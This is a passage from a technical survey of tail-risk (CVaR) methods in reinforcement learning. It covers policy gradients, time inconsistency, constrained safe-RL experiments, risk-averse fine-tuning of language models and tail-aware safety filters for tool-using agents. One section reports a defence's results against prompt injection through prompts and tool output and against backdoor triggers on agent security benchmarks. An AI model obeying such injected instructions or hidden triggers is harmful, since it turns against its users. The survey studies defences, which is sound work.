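$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_y \left\{ y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y - Z)^+\right]\right\}.$$

Here (y − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return Z falls below the target y, or zero if it doesn't. The best target is the VaR. For Agent B at α = 0.1 that is 1.2, and only the catastrophic episodes return less. The average shortfall is 0.0001 × 1,001.2 ≈ 0.10, so the CVaR is 1.2 − 0.10/0.1 ≈ 0.20, as before. Targets of 0 and 2 would give lower values, −1.0 and −7.0.

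For any fixed target, the expression is an ordinary average, which standard algorithms can optimise. In finance, this often reduces the problem to linear programming. But as Tamar and colleagues point out, an investor's choices generally don't affect market prices, while an agent's policy changes how likely each episode is. An algorithm for agents has to account for this.

### The CVaR policy gradient

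Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of the agent's neural network in the direction that improves the objective fastest. Tamar and colleagues derived this direction for CVaR. Let f(z; θ) be the probability density of the return, let ν be its VaR, and suppose that returns are continuous and lie between −b and b. By definition, a fraction α of returns lies below ν:

$$\int_{-b}^{\nu} f(z;\theta)\,dz = \alpha.$$

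The right-hand side is constant, so differentiating by θ gives

$$\int_{-b}^{\nu} \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,dz + f(\nu)\frac{\partial \nu}{\partial\theta} = 0.$$

CVaR is the average return within this region, so its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha}{\partial\theta} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\int_{-b}^{\nu} z\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,dz + \nu f(\nu)\frac{\partial\nu}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

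Substituting the previous equation removes the derivative of ν, and writing ∂f/∂θ as f × ∂(log f)/∂θ turns the integral back into an average over the worst episodes:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[(Z-\nu)\,\frac{\partial \log f(Z;\theta)}{\partial\theta}\;\middle|\;Z\le\nu\right].$$

The same argument works for whole episodes. Only the agent's choice of actions depends on θ, so an algorithm can estimate the gradient from N episodes without knowing how the environment works:

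$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat\nu}(R_i-\hat\nu)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

Here R_i is the return of episode i, π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ν̂ is the VaR of the batch. Only episodes with returns at or below ν̂ contribute to the update, so the factor R_i − ν̂ is never positive and each update makes the actions in these worst episodes less likely.

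The ordinary policy gradient also allows the algorithm to subtract any constant from every return, but for CVaR the constant must be the VaR. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary method to the worst episodes without this subtraction can produce an arbitrarily large error.

An agent with B's strategy would seldom learn anything from this gradient. A batch of 400 episodes has a 96% chance of containing no catastrophe. In that case every return is 1.2, so every factor R_i − ν̂ is zero and the policy does not change.

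Even with unlimited data, the gradient can lead to the wrong strategy. Suppose the agent chooses at the start of each episode, following A's strategy with probability q and B's otherwise. At α = 0.1, its CVaR is 0.20 when q = 0, falls to 0.10 when q = 0.1, and then rises to 1.0 when q = 1. CVaR falls at first because A's returns of 1.0 are lower than B's usual 1.2, so when q is small, A's episodes replace some of B's usual ones in the worst tenth. An agent that starts with q below 0.1 will therefore move towards B, although A's CVaR is five times as high.

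### Blindness to success

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) describes a related trap called "blindness to success". In its example, an agent in a maze earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route passes a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a random payment averaging 32 points. The short route has the better mean, but in its worst 5% of episodes the payment averages about 76 points, so the long route has the better CVaR.

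Training with the CVaR gradient fails to find the long route. Early in training, most episodes reach neither the guard nor the target, and these all have the same low return. They fill the worst 5% of each batch, so the gradient is zero. The agent may take the long route successfully in other episodes, but the algorithm discards those episodes.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that larger batches make this worse. If a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, with β greater than α, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

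$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and batches of 400 episodes, the chance of escaping in a million steps is below one in ten million.

The remedy has two parts. Training begins with a tail level of 1, so the algorithm learns from every episode, and the level then falls gradually to α. On its own, this would teach the agent the short route, which has the better mean. The second part therefore makes the training conditions harder by shifting the simulator's settings, such as the guard's frequency and average fee, after each batch towards those that produced the worst returns.

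Training under harder conditions also reduces the amount of data needed. With α = 0.01, the basic gradient uses only four episodes out of 400. Sampling directly from the worst α of episodes would multiply the gradient's variance by α, enough to offset the loss of the discarded episodes. The algorithm applies importance weights to correct for the altered conditions. Exact weights would cancel the added pessimism on average, but Greenberg and colleagues limit each weight to between 1/5 and 5, so some pessimism can remain. The method requires a simulator that has adjustable conditions and includes the guard.

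Newer methods try to learn from all episodes without control over the simulator. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes several. One combines a risk-averse policy with a policy trained on the mean, which works mainly when the two would choose the same action in most situations. Another, return capping, caps each return at the VaR and spreads the capped total over the steps of the episode. Luo and Delage's own method adds a second term to the CVaR objective, the average of the VaRs at levels between 0 and α. This average equals CVaR, so adding it leaves the best policy unchanged. Unlike CVaR, VaR allows step-by-step learning from every episode, including the successful ones.

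### Critics that predict quantiles

Many reinforcement-learning systems train a second network, called a critic, to predict the return the agent will collect from a given state onwards. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean return, while a distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of returns, usually as a list of quantiles, the values below which given fractions of the returns lie.

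The critic learns each quantile with a lopsided penalty for errors. For the quantile at level u, a prediction q and an observed return z, the loss is

$$\ell_u(z,q) = \begin{cases} u\,(z-q) & \text{if } z \ge q,\\ (1-u)\,(q-z) & \text{if } z < q.\end{cases}$$

At u = 0.1, the loss per unit of error is nine times as large when the prediction is too high as when it is too low. The average loss is lowest when a tenth of the returns lie below the prediction. The algorithm averages the quantiles in the tail to obtain CVaR. It can't train a critic on CVaR directly in this way, because no loss function of this kind has its minimum at CVaR. Cherrat and colleagues treat this as a reason to learn the distribution first and choose the measure of risk afterwards, so that one critic can be used for many objectives.

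The quantiles may be too coarse to include the rarest losses. Tetteh and Fleming use critics with 32 quantiles for cost. With 32 evenly spaced levels, the lowest quantile of a return would be at about 1.6%. For Agent B, all 32 would equal 1.2 even if the critic had unlimited data and made no errors, so the estimated CVaR would be 1.2 instead of 0.20. The critic would need about 5,000 levels to include B's loss.

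### Constraints on cost

When a separate measure of harm exists, a designer can limit it directly instead of folding it into the reward. The standard version maximises the mean return while keeping the mean episodic cost within a budget d. Algorithms usually handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable price on cost:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[C]-d\right).$$

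If the mean cost exceeds the budget, the algorithm raises λ and the agent gives up some return to reduce cost. If the mean cost is below the budget, λ falls. λ responds only to the mean, so two policies with the same mean cost get the same penalty even if their costs are distributed differently.

Chow and colleagues replace the mean with CVaR. They apply Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to the cost, which gives

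$$\min_{\theta,\,y}\,\max_{\lambda\ge0}\; -\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\left(y+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\left[(C-y)^+\right]-d\right).$$

Their algorithms adjust the threshold y, the policy and the multiplier together, and provably converge to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change would improve.

The constraint's strictness depends on its tail level, α, and its budget. Suppose B's catastrophe has a cost of 1,000 and the budget is 25. The CVaR of cost is 1 at α = 0.1, well within the budget, and 100 at α = 0.001. B violates the constraint only if α is below 0.004.

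A tail-based multiplier also needs a tail-based critic to direct the penalty at decisions that lead to the worst outcomes. Tetteh and Fleming describe a method that sets λ from the costs of the last ten training episodes, for which CVaR at α = 0.1 is just the highest cost. The method's critic still predicts mean cost, so a higher λ increases the penalty on cost everywhere without singling out those decisions. A quantile critic can identify them, although neither version made the tail safe on Tetteh and Fleming's hazard-dense navigation tasks.

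### A plan that changes midway

Standard reinforcement learning builds a plan by choosing a good decision at each step. This works for maximising the mean return because a plan that is best at the start is still best halfway through. CVaR lacks this property, a problem known as time inconsistency.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A coin toss decides where the agent starts. After heads, it receives 10. After tails, it can either take a guaranteed 0 or gamble, with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of gaining 100. The objective is CVaR at α = 0.7, the average of the worst 70% of outcomes.

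| | Certain 0 after tails | Gamble after tails |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR before the coin toss | 2.9 | −7.1 |
| CVaR after tails | 0 | 14.3 |

Before the toss, the agent should plan to take the certain 0. If it plans to gamble, the worst 70% of runs include all the losses of 50 and all the payments of 10, but none of the gains. After tails, the payments of 10 are no longer possible, so the worst 70% of the remaining outcomes include half of the gains, and the gamble looks better than the certain 0. An agent that recalculated CVaR at each step would therefore abandon its plan.

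One response is to apply CVaR separately at every step, working backwards from the end. This "nested" or "dynamic" objective is consistent over time, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that it compounds the pessimism of each step. Suppose a return is the sum of 100 independent, normally distributed steps, with a mean of zero and a total standard deviation of 1. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −1.75, but the nested value is −17.5. Dividing the same return into 10,000 steps would give −175. Cherrat and colleagues object to the nested objective because its value depends on how often the agent acts.

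Exponential utility avoids the problem. It and its two extremes, the mean and the worst case, are essentially the only consistent risk measures among those that depend solely on the distribution of outcomes.

### Keeping a running total

The usual fix is to keep CVaR over the whole episode as the objective and give the agent more information. In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott showed that an agent can follow the best plan if it tracks how much reward it has collected. The algorithm fixes a target y, trains the agent to minimise its average shortfall below y, and then searches for the best y.

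In the coin-toss example, the best target is 10. After tails, the certain 0 falls short of it by 10, while the gamble falls short by 60 with probability 0.4, an average shortfall of 24. Gains above 10 don't offset this shortfall, so the agent keeps to its plan. The running total matters when rewards arrive along the way. An agent that had already collected 60 could lose 50 on the gamble and still reach the target.

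*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same construction with rewards learned from people's judgements. Many practical CVaR methods leave out the running total and base the policy on the current state alone. This simplifies training, but the policy may be unable to represent the best plan.

The repair creates another problem, because the agent learns its shortfall only at the end of the episode. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) show that a standard learning rule for long tasks can then settle on a value of zero everywhere, which is useless for choosing actions. They instead reward the agent at each step for reducing the current shortfall. With a target of 10, a first step that earns 4 gets a reward of 4, and further gains stop counting once the total reaches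 10. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, this is the same rule as return capping. Muni and colleagues prove that their method leads to the correct solution, and that one training run can produce policies for every tail level.

### A popular shortcut that fails

A running total can take infinitely many values, so many researchers preferred to track a risk level between 0 and 1. Their method relies on the fact that CVaR equals the lowest average return an opponent could cause by making some outcomes more likely, if the opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. After each step, the algorithm updates the risk level to reflect how much of this limit the opponent has used.

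Hau and colleagues proved that this method can fail however finely the algorithm divides the risk levels. In the coin-toss example with α = 0.5, the opponent can give tails any probability w from 0 to 1. The certain option is then worth 10 − 10w, and the gamble is worth the larger of 10 − 60w and 90w − 50. An agent must choose one option before the opponent picks w. The worst value is 0 for the certain option and −14 for the gamble, so the best possible CVaR is 0.

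The algorithm reverses the order and lets the agent choose after seeing w. The opponent's best choice is then w = 0.6, and the algorithm reports a value of 4, which no real policy can achieve. This error is dangerous because it makes a policy look safer than it is.

The results differ between risk measures. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) is related to CVaR but is stricter and limits the opponent differently.

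| | Evaluating a fixed policy | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Correct | Can fail |
| EVaR | Can fail as first proposed; Hau and colleagues give a correct version | Can fail |
| VaR | Correct | Correct |

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the CVaR failures to contradictory assumptions about the opponent at different steps. It also describes a problem in which no single policy of this type is best for every starting risk level, whatever algorithm produces it, and recommends training a separate policy for each level. Neither result affects methods that use a running total.

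It is easy to make a similar mistake with quantile critics. An agent can use its critic to choose the action with the best CVaR from each state onwards, but Muni and colleagues, citing earlier work by Lim and Malik, report that this generally optimises neither the CVaR of the whole episode nor the nested CVaR.

### What CVaR leaves out

Even a correct algorithm is subject to the limits of CVaR. CVaR averages all the losses in the tail, so many mild losses can produce the same value as a few terrible ones. Suppose a third agent, C, earns 1.2 in nine episodes out of ten and 0.2 in the tenth. It has the same mean as B and the same CVaR at α = 0.1, but it never has a catastrophe.

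| Objective | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Mean-variance, κ = 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Exponential utility, κ = 0.01 | 1.0 | −116 | 1.10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.001 | 1.0 | −48.9 | 0.65 |
| Worst case | 1.0 | −1,000 | 0.2 |

A smaller α would separate B from C but make the estimate less reliable. Cherrat and colleagues show that computing the CVaR can multiply an error in the predicted distribution by up to 1/α. The number of episodes needed for a given precision also grows roughly in proportion to 1/α.

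Spectral risk measures avoid relying on a single level. They take a weighted average of all the quantiles, with weights that never increase from the worst outcome to the best:

$$J_w(Z) = \int_0^1 w(u)\,F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile at level u, and the weights w(u) average 1. Every such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, and the mean is the CVaR at α = 1. The half-and-half objective in the table is one such mixture, which distinguishes B from C while still giving some weight to ordinary performance.

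*Beyond CVaR* (2025) trains agents on spectral measures with distributional critics. Cherrat and colleagues reduce the task to a series of ordinary ones. They calculate the target for each CVaR in the mixture from the current policy, hold these targets fixed while improving the policy, and then recalculate them. Any gain in the simplified objective guarantees at least as large a gain in the real one. The designer still has to choose the weights. Some common choices give unlimited weight to the very worst outcomes, so a tiny error in the predicted distribution can change the score a lot.

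A worst-case objective removes the choice of weights by ignoring probabilities. It would rank B just as low if the catastrophe happened once in a trillion episodes. If every way of driving carries some chance of a fatal crash, a worst-case objective can't distinguish a careful driver from a reckless one. CVaR lies between the mean and the worst case, because the imaginary opponent can't reweight outcomes at α = 1, and the limit on its reweighting disappears as α approaches zero.

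These objectives usually apply to a total, so good steps can make up for bad ones. Shabadi and Alur argue that this is wrong for violations of safety or privacy. For tasks that several agents complete in sequence, they measure the largest loss that any agent causes instead of the sum. For a drone that flies through two rooms, the loss depends on its closest approach to an obstacle in either room, so a wide margin in one room doesn't offset a near miss in the other.

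None of these objectives can penalise a harm that the reward and cost omit or that training never produces. As Godbout and Durand point out, CVaR only multiplies the probabilities of events that can already happen. At α = 0.001, a crash on ice can count for up to a thousand times its frequency in the simulator, but that frequency is zero if the simulator has no icy roads. A worst-case objective also covers only the outcomes that the simulator can produce.

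## Training experiments: does penalising the tail remove it?

A tail objective should at least reduce harms that the simulator produces and the cost measure records. Tetteh and Fleming tested this on simulated robots. Several methods removed the high-cost tail on tasks where the harm was speeding, including some that penalised only the mean cost. But none of the methods they tried brought the tail within budget on tasks where a robot had to drive among hazards.

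### Robots among hazards

The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks that track cost separately from reward. In PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2, a robot drives to a goal past hazards. In PointButton1, it has to press the right button. The layout changes every episode. Each violation adds 1 to the cost for every time step it lasts. An episode can last 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25.

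Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms that maximise return subject to a limit on mean cost, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR at α = 0.1, the average cost of its ten most costly episodes, is also at most 25.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR of cost | CVaR ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
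| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

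None of these results shows an agent that is safe in its worst episodes. A cost of 455 means almost one violation every two steps, so the worst episodes involved repeated violations rather than brief accidents.

Only CPO on PointGoal1 was safe on average and unsafe in the tail, and it barely performed the task. The three algorithms with returns above 25 had mean costs of about twice the budget, so a check of the mean would have rejected their policies. In a later comparison on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box, two more methods had low mean costs (20 and 8) but high CVaRs (204 and 76), and their returns were about zero. These results show that an agent can be safe on average and unsafe in the tail, but they are weaker evidence that this happens in agents anyone would want to deploy.

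### Stronger constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1.

| Constraint | How it restricts the agent | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | A critic predicts where the agent can still avoid violations. Elsewhere, the gated versions ignore reward and minimise violations. | 13 |
| Budget as state | The agent observes how much of its budget remains. Once it has overspent, a penalty replaces the reward. | 4 |
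| Tail-driven multiplier | The price on cost depends on the tail or spread of costs in the last ten training episodes. | 12 |
| Quantile critic | A critic predicts the distribution of future cost for each action, and the agent pays for the worst part of it. | 9 |

All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1 it stayed between 200 and 420. Of the methods that apply a penalty weight to cost, only those with a weight close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget.

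Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that any penalty on cost also penalises doing the task. That would explain why the agents lost return, but it explains less well why some cost remained, since a robot that has stopped pursuing the goal doesn't need to enter a hazard. Alternatively, the agents may have learned badly. Each configuration had only one training run, and only 17 of the PointGoal1 results, including one from an agent without constraints, come from the standard 100-episode test. The experiments don't establish that a safe and capable policy is impossible on these tasks.

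### Running below a speed limit

In the four locomotion tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running, and each step above a speed limit adds a cost of 1. The cost budget is again 25. Tetteh and Fleming compared two standard algorithms with OQ-SAC, which penalises the worst quarter of the costs its critics predict and also explores actions that might be better than currently estimated.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: CVaR |
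|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on the first three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the remaining run had a CVaR of 28.3. It was never tail-safe on the four navigation tasks in the same comparison.

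The tail penalty was not necessary for this success. When Tetteh and Fleming made OQ-SAC penalise the mean cost instead of the tail, it remained tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its average return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. Standard algorithms could also produce tail-safe policies when their training budget for mean cost was 5 or 10 instead of 25. SAC-Lagrangian did so on both tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper, with one run per setting.

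A tail penalty did not always remove the tail. WCSAC, which penalises CVaR at α = 0.1 and assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, reached a CVaR of 180 on Hopper and 34 on Walker2d. However, the normal assumption may not be the cause, because WCSAC's weight on cost was 5, compared with 20 to 30 for OQ-SAC.

The mean penalty probably worked because these failures were common. In 200 test episodes of one SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah, 85 had costs more than ten times the budget. An algorithm that penalises the mean has many such failures to train on, but it would have almost none with Agent B, which loses 1,000 in one episode out of 10,000.

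### When can training control the tail?

Tetteh and Fleming propose that a tail is controllable when safe, high-return episodes are common. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all HalfCheetah test episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d test episodes, usually with high returns. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but they made up only 7% of the total.

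This pattern partly follows from the definition of success. VaR can't exceed CVaR, so a policy with a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1 must stay within the budget in at least 90% of episodes. To predict which tails are controllable, researchers would need to measure the frequency of good safe episodes before finding a tail-safe policy.

A small experiment that varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 also gives the explanation only limited support. It used one training run per setting and kept OQ-SAC's penalty weight on cost fixed.

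| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With one hazard, 90% of episodes were safe and their average return was high, yet the tail was still 1.6 times the budget. This is the study's closest example of a capable agent with a hidden tail, because its mean cost was probably within the budget. With two hazards, only six episodes out of 100 exceeded the budget, but those six must have cost at least 177 on average. Tetteh and Fleming therefore treat frequent safe episodes as an indicator, not a sufficient condition. Each locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did, so some other difference between the two kinds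 of task could be responsible.

The measurements are imprecise. Most results average three training runs, which can differ widely. OQ-SAC's CVaR of 204 on PointPush1 had a standard deviation of 139 between runs. Each CVaR comes from ten episodes, and a catastrophe with a 1% chance per episode would be missing from 37% of 100-episode tests. Even with the perfect score on HalfCheetah, the 95% upper bound on each policy's chance of an unsafe episode is about 3%.

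### A better tail with more catastrophes

Tail risk can fall by one measure while catastrophes become more common by another. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained teams of five agents to defend a simulated company network against an intruder. An agent can restore a compromised machine, which removes the intruder but takes the machine offline. Silva set a budget of 50 restorations per episode and called an episode catastrophic if its mean alert level was above 8.

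| Policy | Test episodes | Mean return | CVaR of return, α = 0.1 | Catastrophic episodes | Episodes over the restoration budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (MAPPO-GAT) | 600 | −3,979 | −5,864 | 3.5% | 100% |
| With cost constraints (C-MAPPO-GAT) | 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% | 0.3% |
| CVaR reweighting (CVaR-MAPPO) | 100 | −5,131 | −6,509 | 9.0% | 100% |
| Random actions | 140 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 10.7% | 100% |
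| No action | 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% | 0% |

The reward-only policy had the best CVaR in the benchmark but about 21 catastrophic episodes, while the constrained policy had a much worse CVaR and no catastrophes. Two longer training runs per method gave the same ordering, with catastrophe rates of 6.3% for the reward-only policy and zero for the constrained one. CVaR measures the tail of the reward, not the alert level or the restorations, so improving it gave no protection against either.

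The policy that did nothing had a better mean and CVaR than the constrained policy, with no catastrophes and no restorations, which makes the constrained policy's safety record less impressive. But doing nothing left the intruder free to act, so a low alert level doesn't mean that the network was safe. The comparison shows that two measures of bad outcomes can rank policies differently, but the catastrophe measure is a poor guide to actual damage.

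CVaR training did badly here, though the test was weak. CVaR-MAPPO learned only from the worst tenth of each batch of episodes, and it scored close to random actions in every column. It had one run of 100 episodes, so it had probably learned very little. Silva also attributes the result to a lack of varied episodes in training. A larger system in the study, ACD³-GAT, combines constraints with a CVaR term and had a CVaR of −11,074. But its published formula subtracts a tenth of the reward signal in the worst episode of each batch of eight, which gives that episode slightly less influence instead of more.

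### Fine-tuning language models on their worst responses

Developers often fine-tune a language model with a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements to score responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied a CVaR policy gradient to this stage, so that the model learns from its lowest-scoring responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared models trained at different tail levels. They also trained an adjustable model that takes the desired tail level as an input. These are their scores for harmlessness, where higher is better:

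| Model | Average over the worst 20% | Average over the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained at α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst tenth improved the tail by about three points over training on nearly the whole distribution, without lowering the broader average. On a different task, writing positive film reviews, the model trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.66 on its worst 20% of reviews, compared with 0.29 for the model trained at α = 0.9, but it scored lower on the worst 80%, at 0.79 compared with 0.89.

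This is good evidence that a tail objective can change the tail it targets. But the main results come from a model with only 70 million parameters, and the networks that scored the tests also supplied the training signal. A model can learn to get better scores from such networks without becoming less harmful. Liu and colleagues checked their results with a separate language model as judge, which also rated the adjustable model above most alternatives. They did not use the judge to compare the models trained at α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, so the three-point gain has no independent check.

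The objective also covers a narrower tail than its name suggests. For a prompt x, a random response Y and a score G, it is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left(G(x,Y)\right)\right].$$

The CVaR covers only the worst responses to each prompt, and the objective then takes an ordinary average over prompts. A prompt that appears once in a hundred million and always produces a harmful answer would therefore have almost no effect on the objective.

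Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, pool the costs of all prompts and responses, so that rare prompts can appear in the tail. Their method compares the new model's costs with those of a reference model at every quantile q and requires a minimum total improvement κ:

$$\int_0^1 \left(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\mathrm{new}}(q)\right)^+ dq \ge \kappa.$$

Chittepu and colleagues report that their method produced responses about as helpful as those from a method that limits mean cost, and less harmful, including on a separate benchmark of harmful requests. But the formula ignores quantiles at which the new model is worse. For example, a model that lowers the cost by 1 for 99% of responses and raises it by 50 for the worst 1% would have a total improvement of 0.99. They acknowledge that the measure alone does not certify an improvement at every quantile. Giving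 more weight to high costs helps, but even a measure that counts only the worst tenth of responses can show an improvement when most of that tenth gets better and the most extreme responses get worse.

A model also can't learn from rare harmful responses unless they occur in training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that a model's own samples may contain very few of these responses, and trains a second model to produce them.

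### Agents that use tools

Recent tail methods for multi-step language-model agents tend to control the agent from outside. In *R2V Agent*, Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to decide at each step whether a cheap model should continue or hand over to a stronger one. They replayed each task with five random sets of disturbances, such as failing tools and missing observations, and constrained the CVaR of the network's loss across them. On a set of command-line tasks, success rose from 81.1% to 93.3%, with the stronger model handling 33.9% of steps. A simpler rule had to use the stronger model for 66.0% of steps to reach similar reliability. These are average success rates, so they don't show how much the worst cases improved, and part of the gain comes from using a better model.

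Pan and colleagues' method, Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety (TAS), leaves the agent's model unchanged and filters its steps as it works. Before each step, TAS samples 200 versions of what the agent might produce, estimates their costs and takes a weighted average of the worst 5%. If this average exceeds what remains of a shared budget of 20, TAS rejects the step and tries another action. After repeated failures, it stops the task with a fixed safe response.

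Pan and colleagues compared TAS with eleven other defences on three benchmarks. On Agent Security Bench, attackers hide instructions in the user's prompt or in a tool's output, or plant a backdoor that a trigger activates. Averaged over four models, their success rates were:

| Attack | No defence | Best alternative | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Instructions in tool output | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
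| Backdoor | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

Performance without attacks was about the same, at 63.6% compared with 61.8% before. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, TAS reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%, and the agent completed more of its tasks. TAS required about 2.3 times as much computation.

These gains are large, but it is less clear how much of them comes from using a tail measure. When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with an average, the success rate of prompt attacks on GPT-5.2 rose from 48.4% to 77.8%. But the average of all cases can't exceed the average of the worst ones, so if the budget stayed at 20, the change also made the filter more lenient. A fairer comparison would have tightened the budget for the average, as Tetteh and Fleming did for their robots. TAS also weights the samples within the tail, giving the costliest only about 5% more weight than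 the least costly one in the worst 5%. Its spectral measure is therefore almost the same as CVaR, yet removing the weights raised the success rate to 63.0%, which such a small difference can't easily explain.

The cost measure relies on how an action looks. Fixed rules search the tool's name and inputs for words such as "delete" or "payment", for personal data and for addresses outside the company. A language model adds its own risk score for the tool call and its context. Suppose an agent enters the wrong dose in an internal medical record, using a tool with a harmless name and no personal data in the call. The rules would assign a cost of 2.6, well within the budget of 20, so catching the error would depend on the language model. Neither part of the score measures what happens to the patient. The 200 samples also cover variation in the agent's output, so they may not include unusual behaviour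 by the software it acts on.

### Losses that no training run contains

The tails measured in these studies cover at least the worst 5% of outcomes, and many of the failures were frequent. Such experiments can show that a training method improves the measured tail under the simulated conditions, but not that it would remove a loss like Agent B's, because a few hundred test episodes would probably look perfect whether or not the method had removed it.

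More simulated episodes would help only with losses that the simulator can produce. Silva counts restorations as a stand-in for downtime, but restoring the wrong machine in a real company might also stop a payment system or erase the only copy of some data.

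## Stress tests: searching for the conditions in which an agent fails

Testers who can choose an agent's conditions can run a stress test instead of waiting for a rare failure. In a stress test, they look for or create conditions in which the agent is likely to fail. Some testers want to find one failure, study it and fix its cause. Others want to estimate the failure probability, which is the chance that an episode drawn from the conditions of use ends in catastrophe.

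Finding a failure isn't enough to estimate this probability. If a car crashes on its fifth trip over black ice, the tester learns that its policy is dangerous on ice, but still needs to know how common black ice is and whether the car also crashes for other reasons.

### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind attempted both tasks on a simulated car that had to avoid hitting the walls of a racetrack and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. Each episode began from a random condition, either the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose.

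After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, so testing the agent would take longer than training it.

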